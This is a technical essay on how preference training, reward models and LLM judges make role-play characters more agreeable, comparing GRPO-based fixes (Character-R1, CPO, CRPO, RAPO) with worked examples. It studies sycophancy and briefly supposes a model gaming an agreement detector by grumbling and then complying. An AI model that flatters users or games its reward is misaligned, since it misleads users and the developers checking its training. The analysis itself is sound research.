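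$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best possible model. This reweighting is called an exponential tilt. For any two replies *a* and *b*, it gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

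Suppose the mechanic has two possible replies. Before training, the model gives the curt one with probability 0.60 and the softened one with probability 0.40. The reward is 0.7 for the curt reply and 0.8 for the softened one. With β at 0.1, the reward gap divided by β is 1, so training multiplies the softened reply's odds by *e*, about 2.72. Its odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, a probability of 0.64. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is *e*² and the softened reply's probability rises to 0.83.

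Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 means that labellers choose the softened reply 52.5% of the time, so a nearly even split can reverse the character's usual behaviour. If they chose it 56% of the time, in line with the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature, the softened reply would reach a probability of 0.88 even with β at 0.1.

If the two rewards are swapped, the same calculation raises the curt reply's probability from 0.60 to 0.80 with β at 0.1. Training makes the reply with the higher reward more probable relative to the other, whether it is warm or curt, so the dispute is about which reply gets the higher reward. DPO is designed to reach the same solution, which is why the deliberately disagreeable labels in BIG5-CHAT could make a small model more disagreeable.

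A reward that slightly favours warmth also does the most damage when the curt and softened replies start out about equally likely. If SFT on a novelist's dialogue had already raised the curt reply's probability to 0.99, the original rewards would raise the softened one's only from 0.01 to about 0.03 with β at 0.1.

Best-of-N sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of several replies, can enlarge an advantage more abruptly. If softened replies always score even slightly higher than curt ones, the best of five will be curt only when all five are. When each reply has a 0.60 probability of being curt, that happens 8% of the time. Cho and colleagues build their DPO pairs from the best and worst of five replies, so a judge that consistently scores warm replies slightly higher could mislabel most of such a data set.

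### When the learned reward favours agreement

A reward model learns from many comparisons, and labellers may favour agreement in only some of them. Shapira and colleagues work out when those comparisons, taken together, teach the model to reward agreement. They consider a user with a false belief and divide the possible replies into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. For the mechanic, the two groups would be softened replies and curt ones.

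Let Δ be the average reward of the agreeing replies minus that of the correcting ones, weighted by how often the reference model writes each. If training moves the model only slightly, agreement becomes more common when Δ is positive. To connect Δ to the labellers, take an agreeing reply *y₁* and a correcting reply *y₀*, find the probability that a labeller prefers *y₁*, and convert it to log-odds. The average over all such pairs measures the labellers' bias:

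$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Theorem 4 assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the labellers exactly and that the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly. Under these assumptions, Δ is positive exactly when *B* is positive, because the formula makes the log-odds of each choice equal to the difference in reward, and the two averages are therefore the same.

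*B* can be negative even when softened replies win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten of the model's softened replies win 60% of comparisons with curt ones, but the remaining tenth are so gushing that they win only 1%. Softened replies then win 54% of comparisons overall. But a 60% win rate is a log-odds of about +0.41, and a 1% win rate is about −4.60, so *B* is about −0.09 and the average reward favours the curt replies. A developer who only counts wins could misjudge the direction of the bias.

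Real labellers do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Theorem 5 allows for this with ε, the average error in the fitted choice probabilities, and δ, a margin that keeps both the true and fitted probabilities between δ and 1 − δ:

$$\Delta(x) \;\ge\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With an average error of 0.02 and probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, the last term is 0.125. If labellers choose the softened reply 56% of the time, *B* is about 0.24, and the theorem guarantees a reward for softness. If they choose it 52.5% of the time, *B* is 0.1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The reward model's errors could cancel a very small bias before training enlarges it.

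More training does not always enlarge the tendency that appears first, because under strong optimization the exponential gives enormous weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every softened reply scores 0.8, while 95% of the curt ones score 0.7 and the rest are vivid enough to score 1.5. The softened replies have the higher average, and with β at 1 their share rises slightly, from 0.40 to 0.41. With β at 0.1, it falls to about 0.01. Shapira and colleagues give a similar counterexample. A reward that occasionally gives an excellent curt reply a very high score could therefore keep the mechanic curt.

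### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions with some pressure from the user. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. In other cases, the user asks whether the model is sure of its answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

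The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On the rest, the reward usually favoured correction. The two instructions also produced different styles, so some of the agreeing replies' advantage may come from an encouraging tone. This possibility weakens the evidence about false beliefs, but the problem remains for role-play, because rewarding an encouraging tone would soften the mechanic too.

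To test the predicted effect of optimization, the researchers sampled replies from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. The same SFT model also agreed with users more often after PPO training.

Reward models differ widely in how readily a user's suggestion changes their rankings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model that had initially ranked the right answer higher switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. The rate ranged from 11.7% to 86.9%, depending on the model and the questions. A developer's choice of reward model could matter more than the average bias of human raters.

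Sharma and colleagues' results from actual training are mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who had written a poem. However, best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made another model less likely to repeat such mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues that pre-training and SFT are the main sources of sycophancy, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) finds that before post-training, models rarely abandon an answer when a user objects.

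### Agreement hidden in a rubric

A developer can avoid human labels by giving a judge a rubric, but the rubric may unintentionally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values that they expected to favour sycophantic replies, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

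The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, once with a rubric that emphasised each value and once with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases on average, compared with 36.93% for the models trained to favour its opposite. The difference was in this direction for all 20 values. On average, it grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The exponential tilt predicts this kind of growth, but the effect was modest even for values chosen to produce it. For some of the values in a separate set of 20 chosen at random, the models trained to favour the opposite agreed inappropriately more often.

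The second-largest difference, 4.66 points, was for narrative integrity, which a role-play rubric might include. Ding and colleagues' role-play benchmark already includes helpfulness, and CharacterEval includes empathy. Gandhi and colleagues' judge-trained models became over-accommodating even without such criteria.

### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from agreeing replies. Among all models that agree no more often than the reference model, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would produce. Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one, and that training finds it if the reward of each agreeing reply is lower by

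$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}, \qquad m_a = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, A(x,y) = a\big]$$

Here *A* is 1 for an agreeing reply and 0 for a correcting one. In the mechanic's case, *m₁* is *e*⁸ and *m₀* is *e*⁷ when β is 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1. Subtracting the penalty lowers the softened reply's reward to 0.7, the same as the curt reply's, so the softened reply's probability stays at 0.40 instead of rising to 0.64.

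The correction prevents training from making the model more agreeable, but it does not fix a reference model that is already too agreeable. If the reference model thanked the user 90% of the time, the trained model could still do so. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested whether this minimal penalty preserves the other benefits of training better than a cruder one, although they cite earlier work in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score.

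The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. A model playing a mechanic, for example, might learn to grumble enough to pass as refusing and then ring the doctor anyway. Some characters, such as a meek clerk, should agree. Shapira and colleagues penalize agreement only when the user's belief is false, so a role-play version would have to penalize it only when the profile gives the character reason to refuse.

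### A rubric that names fidelity

A simpler remedy is to give the judge a rubric that rewards fidelity. Suppose the rubric adds 0.2 to the curt reply's reward and nothing to the softened one's. The curt reply now scores 0.9 to the softened reply's 0.8, and training raises its probability to 0.80, as in the example with the rewards swapped. The judge is still biased towards agreement, but the fidelity criterion outweighs that bias, so further optimization makes the mechanic more curt.

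Sharma and colleagues obtained a similar effect by instruction alone. Before the reward model scored a reply, they showed it a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and told the assistant to ignore the user's own mistakes. Best-of-N sampling then consistently chose less sycophantic replies than with the ordinary reward model. The rubrics that Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote to oppose agreeable values also lowered the average, but only from 37.89% under a neutral judge to 36.93%.

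The bias could still decide close cases. The grudging answer "I'll think about it. Don't fuss." sounds like the mechanic, so a judge might give it 0.15 for fidelity, close to the curt reply's 0.2. If it also gets the full 0.1 for being accommodating, it wins 0.95 to 0.9. A fidelity rubric may prevent gushing thanks, but the mechanic may still give way a little too often.

### From factual questions to fiction

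Most of this evidence concerns assistants that talk to users about facts, opinions or personal problems, and people may want something else from fiction. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose a chatbot that made them feel understood, but most people don't want that from a villain. Someone who asks for advice about a real quarrel may enjoy hearing that they were right, yet find a villain dull if he agrees with them.

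A model's role can also affect how readily it defers to the user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models descriptions of the users they were talking to. This information made the models more likely to challenge the user's view of the problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position when debating. The models gave more emotional validation in both roles. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report that three kinds of sycophancy produce very similar text but have clearly distinct representations inside the model. A reward model's tendency to accept a wrong answer about muscle and fat may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would score the mechanic's refusal to see a doctor.

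Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward will favour agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, partly because that person may share the prompt's mistaken belief. Role-play users who vote on replies to their own messages are in this position, unlike annotators who read somebody else's scene. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with the conjecture, but the three data sets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

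The mathematics also applies to fiction, because the exponential tilt works for any property of a reply, including softness that the character's profile rules out. But the 30–40% figure for factual prompts can't replace a measurement of *B* on hostile characters.

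## The case that redesigned rewards can keep characters distinct

Training amplifies whatever it rewards, so rewarding the right replies should keep a character distinct. On this view, characters become generic and pleasant because of specific flaws in the reward, which developers can fix without giving up reinforcement learning. Most of the proposed fixes apply to GRPO, where the problem starts with how the algorithm uses a judge's scores.

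### From scores to advantages

For a group of *G* replies to the same prompt, GRPO turns each reward *R* into an advantage, which is its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R + \epsilon}$$

Here *R̄* is the average, *s_R* is the standard deviation, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes a reply more probable, and a negative one less probable.

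Suppose the model playing the mechanic writes four replies, and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.071, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would give the same advantages, and so would 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the overall size of the differences.

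Small scoring errors can therefore affect training as much as real differences in quality. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *CPO* that a judge may give the same reply 0.8 one time and 0.7 or 0.9 another. Even if all four of the mechanic's replies deserve 0.8, such errors could produce the scores in the example, and training would make one reply more likely and another less likely for no reason.

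Random scoring errors tend to cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias toward warmth does not. GRPO can magnify even a small bias because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If three curt replies score 0.80 and a warm one scores 0.81, the warm reply's advantage is +1.73. In the exponential tilt with β at 0.1, which lacks this division, the same 0.01 gap would raise the warm reply's odds by only about 10%.

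Comparing replies only with one another causes a different problem. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRPO* that the best reply in a group will get a positive advantage even if every reply is out of character. If the mechanic thanks the user in all four replies, GRPO reinforces the best-written one.

The advantage also applies to the whole reply. Write ρ for a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. Leaving out the penalty for straying from the reference model, GRPO maximises

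$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much in one update. Every token in a reply has the same *A*, so if the reply scores well because of its remark about the bilge pump, a stock gesture in the same reply gets equal credit.

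### Rewards that a program can check

A developer can avoid a judge's errors by rewarding something a program can verify. RAIDEN-R1, a method from 2025, does this by matching keywords. If a user asked the mechanic where she used to work, a program could look for "engine room" in her answer. The check doesn't favor warm answers, but it would still pass one such as "How kind of you to ask! I spent forty wonderful years in the engine room."

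In *Character-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise such signals as partial and fragile, and extend the checks to the model's reasoning. Before replying, the model must name the aspects of the character that matter and describe them briefly. It chooses from ten labels, including knowledge, style, worldview, emotion and memory. One reward checks whether the labels exactly match the correct ones. Another measures how many words the description shares with a reference description, and a third does the same for the reply and a reference reply.

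These rewards vary by different amounts for different characters, so Character-R1 sorts the profiles into seven groups by similarity and keeps a running average and standard deviation of each reward for each group. Before adding the rewards up, it subtracts the group's average from each one and divides by the standard deviation. All the replies that GRPO compares come from the same character, so the subtracted averages cancel out. Dividing by the standard deviation still stops one type of reward from dominating just because its scores vary more.

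The main test was CharacterBench, which has 22,859 annotated samples with 3,956 characters and uses a trained model to score responses out of 5. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 3.726 before training, 3.589 after SFT and 3.832 after Character-R1. The Character-R1 average dropped to 3.774 without the reference-reply reward, 3.777 without the labels and 3.804 without the normalisation. The largest gains were in memory, from 3.94 to 4.44, and factual accuracy, from 2.36 to 2.69, while human-likeness fell slightly.

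The labels correspond to the qualities that CharacterBench measures, and the 650 training examples came from the same collection, so the model may have learned partly to recognise what a CharacterBench question is testing. But it also improved on SocialBench, a set of questions about characters and social situations that it had not trained on. Its average score was 0.769, compared with 0.727 before training and 0.742 after SFT.

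Checking words has obvious limits for a disagreeable character. The mechanic's curt reply has 20 words, and changing "Shoulder's fine" to "Shoulder's bad" would still leave 19 of them matching.

The tone of a reference reply also affects the reward. One CharacterBench character is a birthday cake that has turned poisonous, speaks venomously and enjoys making people suffer. When a user asks what kind of cake she used to be, the reference reply recalls a time when she was "filled with love and longing for the world". Playing the same character, the model trained with Character-R1 remembers "a pure heart and the purest joy." A villain can have tender memories, but developers who want the character to sound venomous should check the reference replies before training.

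Tang and colleagues present this answer as accurate recall because the model correctly says that she was a fresh cream fruit cake. That detail is in the reference reply but not in the printed profile or conversation. Unless the printed context is incomplete, the model had probably trained on this example, which would make the answer poor evidence of faithful role-play.

### Scoring replies side by side

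Ye and colleagues keep the judge but change what it reads. In ordinary GRPO, the judge scores each reply alone. In comparative policy optimization (CPO), it reads the whole group and scores the replies together. If *I* is the rubric and *o₁* to *o_G* are the replies, the two arrangements are

$$\text{GRPO: } r_i = \mathrm{RM}(o_i \mid I) \qquad\qquad \text{CPO: } \{r_1,\dots,r_G\} = \mathrm{RM}(\{o_1,\dots,o_G\} \mid I)$$

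Ye and colleagues score replies in groups because people judge partly by comparison. A reader might be unsure whether to give the mechanic's grudging "I'll think about it. Don't fuss." 0.7 or 0.8, but see at once that it suits her less than the curt reply. They report that scoring in groups raised the judge's agreement with people by about 20%. They also deduct points for overlong replies, which removes the incentive for the padding that Gandhi and colleagues saw.

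The CPO and GRPO runs used the same settings, with 16 replies per group and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. On CharacterEval, CPO's average score was higher than GRPO's by 0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.04 for LLaMA-3-8B. On CharacterBench, it was higher by 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.05 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.04 for Qwen2.5-14B. Both benchmarks use five-point scales, so these differences are small.

CPO also won more often than GRPO and SFT in CharacterArena, Ye and colleagues' own test, where two models each talk with the same simulated user and a judge compares the complete conversations. Comparing complete conversations could reveal a mechanic who softens over several turns. But CharacterArena uses the same 294 profiles as CPO's training, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles new characters.

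Comparison reduces noise but doesn't remove a judge's bias. A judge with a slight bias toward warmth may even pick the warm reply more reliably when it compares that reply directly with curt ones. CPO then turns that ranking into advantages with the same formula as GRPO.

In an independent trial, Xu and colleagues applied CPO to Qwen2.5-7B with their own data and reward, and the model's character-fidelity score on CoSER's test fell from 37.4 to 28.7 out of 100. GRPO lowered the score less, to 34.5. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and CPO might have done better with other settings, but the trial provides no evidence that comparative scoring alone restores character fidelity.

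### A generic reply in every group

CRPO, or character-centric group relative policy optimization, targets the generic reply directly. It keeps Character-R1's rewards but splits them into a task reward and a style reward. Some prompts are harder than others, so it compares task rewards within the group, as GRPO does. A character's style, on the other hand, should meet the same standard whatever the prompt. CRPO therefore compares style rewards with a running average *μ_c* and standard deviation *σ_c* for that character:

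$$A_i^{\text{style}} = \frac{R_i^{\text{style}} - \mu_c}{\sigma_c + \epsilon}, \qquad A_i = \lambda A_i^{\text{task}} + (1-\lambda)A_i^{\text{style}}$$

The weight λ is 0.55. Suppose the mechanic's style rewards have averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model writes four grateful replies. The best has a task advantage of +1.41 but a style reward of 0.4, so its style advantage is −2. Its overall advantage is 0.55 × 1.41 − 0.45 × 2, or about −0.12. Ordinary GRPO could have reinforced this reply because it was the best of the four, but CRPO slightly discourages it.

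But the running average comes from the model's own replies, so if the mechanic has been grateful since training began, her average will already be low and gratitude will count as normal.

CRPO therefore includes in each group of seven one reply from the model with the character's profile removed, which Tang and colleagues call a contrastive anchor. Suppose a smaller group has three in-character replies, each with a style reward of 0.8. On their own, they would all have an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. If a generic reply with a reward of 0.2 is added, their advantages rise to +0.58 each and the generic reply's is −1.73.

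The same calculation shows a weakness. If the three replies are grateful but mention the engine room, their style rewards might be 0.25, just above the generic reply's 0.2, and each would still get +0.58. The anchor therefore favors replies with traces of the profile over replies with none, even if they also express gratitude.

Tang and colleagues' account of the arithmetic is also unclear. To get the anchor's effect, they compare the style rewards with the character's running average and then normalise them within the group. Taken literally, the second step cancels the first, because shifting and rescaling all the rewards by the same amounts doesn't change their relative positions within the group. Splitting the rewards could still help, since it gives style a fixed weight however little the style rewards vary.

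CRPO loosens the penalty for diverging from the reference model when a character's lines are hard to predict. This could help the mechanic, because the penalty preserves some of the reference model's politeness. CRPO also shrinks an update when the model assigns similar probabilities to the in-character and generic replies. The published setting for this appears to be 0.02, which would limit the reduction to 2%.

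The table shows results on CharacterBench for Qwen3-8B, including versions of CRPO that lack the anchor or the split between task and style. Scores are out of 5.

| Measure | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | CRPO | CRPO, no anchor | CRPO, no split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 measures | 3.701 | 3.673 | 3.829 | 4.043 | 3.942 | 3.811 |
| Behaviour consistency (bot) | 3.819 | 3.650 | 4.094 | 4.469 | 4.219 | 4.175 |
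| Empathetic responsiveness | 2.808 | 2.795 | 3.097 | 3.354 | 3.317 | 3.228 |
| Human-likeness | 3.445 | 3.030 | 3.405 | 3.300 | 3.215 | 3.010 |
| Engagement | 3.270 | 3.075 | 3.295 | 3.130 | 3.025 | 2.915 |

CRPO beat GRPO by 0.214 on average. Removing the anchor eliminated about half of that gain, and removing the split eliminated all of it. Adding more than one generic reply brought no further benefit. With Llama-3.2-3B, the gain over GRPO was only 0.051. CRPO used the same 650 CharacterBench training examples as Character-R1, so its gains too may reflect learning the benchmark.

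Four graduate students also talked to 20 of the characters and compared the models without knowing which was which. A model won a comparison only if it was better in both knowledge and style, and CRPO did best overall.

One published conversation resembles the mechanic's situation. Xiaoming, a determined young woman who sells sweet potatoes in Ho Chi Minh City, has told the user that she gets no holidays. The user suggests that her hours must be flexible. With Humanish-Roleplay, a model trained with SFT and DPO, she answers, "You're right, I should make more time." With another reinforcement-learning method, she concedes that her business is flexible. With the CRPO model, she replies, "I don't have any holidays. (I need to work every day to support myself!)" This is one selected example of a trained character resisting a user's suggestion, and the average scores don't measure how often that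 happens.

### More credit for words that depend on the profile

Xu and colleagues redesign the last step, which otherwise gives every token in a reply the same credit. Their method, role-aware policy optimization (RAPO), gives more weight to tokens that depend on the profile.

To find those tokens, RAPO runs each reply through the model with the profile and again without it. At each position it calculates the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy is low when the model is nearly sure of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. If *P* is the profile, *C* the conversation and *v* a possible next token, the entropy and the difference between the two runs are

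$$H_t(P) = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid P, C, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid P, C, y_{<t}), \qquad |s_t| = \big|H_t(P) - H_t(\varnothing)\big|$$

Suppose four words are equally likely to come next when the model has no profile, so the entropy is 1.39. With the mechanic's profile, "engine" has a probability of 0.85 and the other three words have 0.05 each, so the entropy falls to 0.59. The difference is 0.80, well above RAPO's threshold of 0.1, so the token counts as role-specific.

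When a reply has a positive advantage, RAPO strengthens the update on its role-specific tokens, with a cap of 0.2 on the extra weight. When the advantage is negative, it weakens the update on those tokens, with a cap of 0.1. RAPO therefore penalizes a failed attempt at the mechanic's voice slightly less than a failed stock phrase, which leaves the model more room to explore that voice.

Entropy can miss the change that a disagreeable character needs. Suppose that without the profile, the mechanic's reply begins with "Thank" nine times in ten and "Shoulder's" once in ten, and that the profile reverses those odds. The entropy is 0.33 in both cases, so RAPO classifies the opening as generic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss shifts of this kind. The threshold is also lenient, since half of all tokens in 100 examples from a model trained with GRPO counted as role-specific.

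RAPO works with Psy-CoT, a format for the model's reasoning. The model first reads the situation, then works out the character's emotional reaction, and then decides what the character would do. The middle step is called "psychological empathy", but the model should keep the character's biases and blind spots. It may decide to mask an emotion or use it against someone, and it can aim to provoke, deflect or dominate. The mechanic, for example, could still snub someone after this reasoning, because it doesn't have to make her wiser or kinder.

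Xu and colleagues compared RAPO with GRPO using the same data, reward and reasoning format, so the comparison isolates the effect of the token weights fairly well. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, alongside a version trained by SFT on CoSER's book dialogue.

| Training | Character fidelity, CoSER (0–100) | CharacterBench average (out of 5) | CharacterEval average (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
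| None | 37.42 | 3.64 | 3.09 |
| GRPO | 34.45 | 3.68 | 3.29 |
| RAPO | 37.50 | 3.75 | 3.33 |
| SFT on book dialogue | 45.17 | 3.50 | 2.87 |

RAPO beat GRPO on all three measures. On character fidelity, however, GRPO had made the model worse, and RAPO only matched the starting model. RAPO's average across CoSER's four measures rose from 41.3 to 47.7, but the gain came from the other three, which cover how human the characters seem and how coherent the story is. With Llama-3.1-8B, RAPO scored below GRPO on character fidelity.

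SFT on book dialogue did far better on fidelity, but worse than no training on the other two benchmarks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since CoSER's training data and test scenes are very similar. That explanation is plausible, but redesigned rewards still lack a clear win on the measure closest to their aim.

The Psy-CoT reasoning format also helped. Without it, RAPO averaged 44.7 on CoSER, slightly below the 45.7 of an SFT model trained on the same data, also without it.

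Xu and colleagues also varied the weight that RAPO applies to role-specific tokens in unsuccessful replies. When they penalized these tokens more heavily, the model's entropy fell from 1.3 to 0.6, meaning that its phrasing became less varied. Entropy also fell with no adjustment, but with RAPO's usual setting it rose to about 2.0 and stayed there. This supports the claim that ordinary training drives a model towards stock phrases, although they report only entropy for this experiment, not fidelity.

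Human judges preferred RAPO's replies to those of the other reinforcement-learning methods in 55–60% of comparisons, and to those of the untrained models in 70%. The judges used the same four criteria as the rubric that supplied the reward, so they would not have noticed a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Distinct, but possibly still agreeable

These studies report whether a scoring model or a human judge finds the characters accurate, consistent, human and engaging, but none measures agreeableness directly. A mechanic who talks about bilge pumps and bad shoulders while thanking the user would be distinct from every other character and still be just as agreeable as the default assistant.

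Some of the measures relate to warmth, and their results are mixed. CRPO raised empathetic responsiveness, which CharacterBench defines as noticing the user's feelings and responding with appropriate empathy, from 2.81 to 3.35. This was one of its larger gains, but human-likeness and engagement fell below the untrained model's scores. The empathy score is averaged over kind and unkind characters, so the rise could mean that only the gentle characters became gentler or that all of them did. With RAPO, CharacterEval's empathy score rose from 3.16 to 3.35, but CharacterBench's emotion score fell slightly, from 3.12 to 3.07.

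SocialBench comes closest to testing disagreeable characters. Some of its questions test how characters behave in groups, with separate scores for positive, neutral and negative social preferences. On the negative ones, Qwen3-8B fell slightly from 0.870 before training to 0.831 after GRPO and 0.852 after CRPO. Llama-3.2-3B, which had more room to improve, rose from 0.669 to 0.713 with GRPO and 0.775 with CRPO. Neither result suggests that reinforcement learning removes a model's ability to play uncooperative characters.

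The weakest result on those questions came from CoSER's 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained by imitation. It scored 0.734 on positive preferences but only 0.159 on negative ones. Trouble with the question format would probably have lowered both scores, so the gap suggests that the model had particular difficulty with uncooperative characters. Tang and colleagues didn't test the Llama model it was built from, so the cause may not be the training on novels. Still, the result casts some doubt on the argument that book dialogue teaches models hostility as well as other behavior.

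The rewards still contain some of the standards that favour pleasantness. Character-R1's ten labels include safety and engagement, which means encouraging the user to continue. Another label, "empathetic", is defined broadly enough to include sarcasm, contempt and criticism. Yet in Xiaoming's conversation, the Character-R1 model first described her emotion as "Unwilling to explain" and then filled in the empathetic label with "Understanding and supportive", though her reply was still firm.

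Xu and colleagues' rubric is similarly divided. They instruct the judge that a flawed character should not think like "an omniscient therapist", which clearly supports a character like the mechanic. But the judge must also consider whether the reply shows fitting emotional intelligence, with empathy and control of tension as examples, and whether it leaves the user something to respond to. A pointed remark can meet the last requirement, as the mechanic's curt reply about the bilge pump probably does. A flat "No." probably doesn't, even though it is sometimes what she would say.

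### Escaping the generic reply by exaggeration

A model can also avoid the generic reply by exaggerating the character. CRPO's anchor has no profile, so a caricature differs from it more than a restrained portrayal does. RAPO gives extra weight to words that depend on the profile, whether or not they suit the moment. Zhu's DPO study showed that piling up character markers can raise a persona score.

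An example from Xu and colleagues shows how this might look. In their trained model's continuation of Dr. Orrick's scene, her "amber eyes narrow", her hand brushes the scar on her nose, and she says, "Hexagonal grid. 4.7 meters. Not geological." The clipped speech is an improvement on the untrained model's order to stay close. But her eye colour and scar have nothing to do with the cavern of black crystal she is looking at. Xu and colleagues count both details as successes because they come from the profile. A reader might tire of the scar if the model kept mentioning it over 60 turns.

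It is unclear from these scores whether exaggeration is a general problem. Human-likeness fell under CRPO, which is consistent with exaggeration but could have other causes. RAPO raised CharacterBench's believability score from 3.03 to 3.34, which is some evidence against a general problem. CRPO's reference replies may also limit exaggeration, since a reply crammed with markers would share fewer of its words with a restrained reference.

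A better test would put the same character in scenes that call for different behaviour. The mechanic should snub the user who tells her to see a doctor and be patient with the trainee who asks about a fuel pump. A model that has learned a caricature would be rude to both, and one that has partly reverted to the default assistant behaviour would be kind to both. The published results for Character-R1, CRPO and RAPO don't include such a pair of scenes.

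## Whether reward models and judges recognise a disagreeable reply as faithful

Most of the redesigned rewards still rely on a reward model or a judge, so the mechanic stays curt only if that scorer ranks her curt reply above the softened one. Even a slight preference for the softened reply can cause trouble, because training amplifies a scorer's bias. Abdulhai and colleagues' judge agreed with people about consistency roughly as often as people agreed with one another, but that result is an average over many characters and doesn't show how the judge treats a rude one.

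### Scores on role consistency

The most direct evidence comes from RoleRMBench, Ding and colleagues' benchmark of paired replies. It tests seven abilities: storytelling, scene changes, role consistency, following instructions, safety, coherence over many turns, and attractiveness (holding the user's interest with expressive language). Role consistency covers the character's identity, tone, behaviour and worldview, and includes resisting a user who tries to draw the character away from them. A kind user who coaxes the mechanic towards seeing a doctor is doing roughly that.

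The table shows the percentage of pairs that each scorer got right. Guessing would give 50%.

| Scorer | Kind | Role consistency | Average of seven abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | Reward model for role-play | 80.3 | 88.3 |
| Tulu 3 70B | General reward model | 70.4 | 70.4 |
| InternLM2 20B | General reward model | 67.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 66.9 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | Judge | 66.2 | 67.6 |
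| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| CharacterRM | Reward model for role-play | 56.3 | 61.1 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | General reward model | 45.1 | 52.0 |
| OffsetBias 8B | General reward model | 39.4 | 47.2 |

Even RoleRM, which Ding and colleagues built for this task, did worse on role consistency than on any other ability. CharacterRM did little better than guessing, which is worrying because many role-play studies report results on CharacterEval, the benchmark it comes from. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

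The differences between the models are uncertain because the test set appears to be small. All the role-consistency scores fit a test set of 71 pairs, which would mean RoleRM got 57 right and the best general reward model got 50, a lead of seven pairs. The models below 50% may not actually tend to prefer the wrong reply, because guessing on 71 pairs would usually give a score between 38% and 62%.

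### Pairs that the annotators dropped

The chosen replies in RoleRMBench come from novels, films and television scripts, so many of them should be as blunt as their writers made them. However, Ding and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 rephrase them so that a scorer couldn't recognise the human line by its style. When the original wording was used, annotators disagreed 14.2% of the time, partly because the human lines sometimes looked less polished than the generated ones. Rephrasing cut the rate to 2.8%. This made the comparison fairer, but the mechanic's speech is deliberately rough, and a rewrite could remove some of that roughness even if it kept her meaning.

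The rule for keeping pairs may be a bigger problem. It required the chosen reply to be no worse than the other on any standard, including helpfulness. Read literally, this rule drops the mechanic's pair and every other pair in which the more faithful reply is less helpful.

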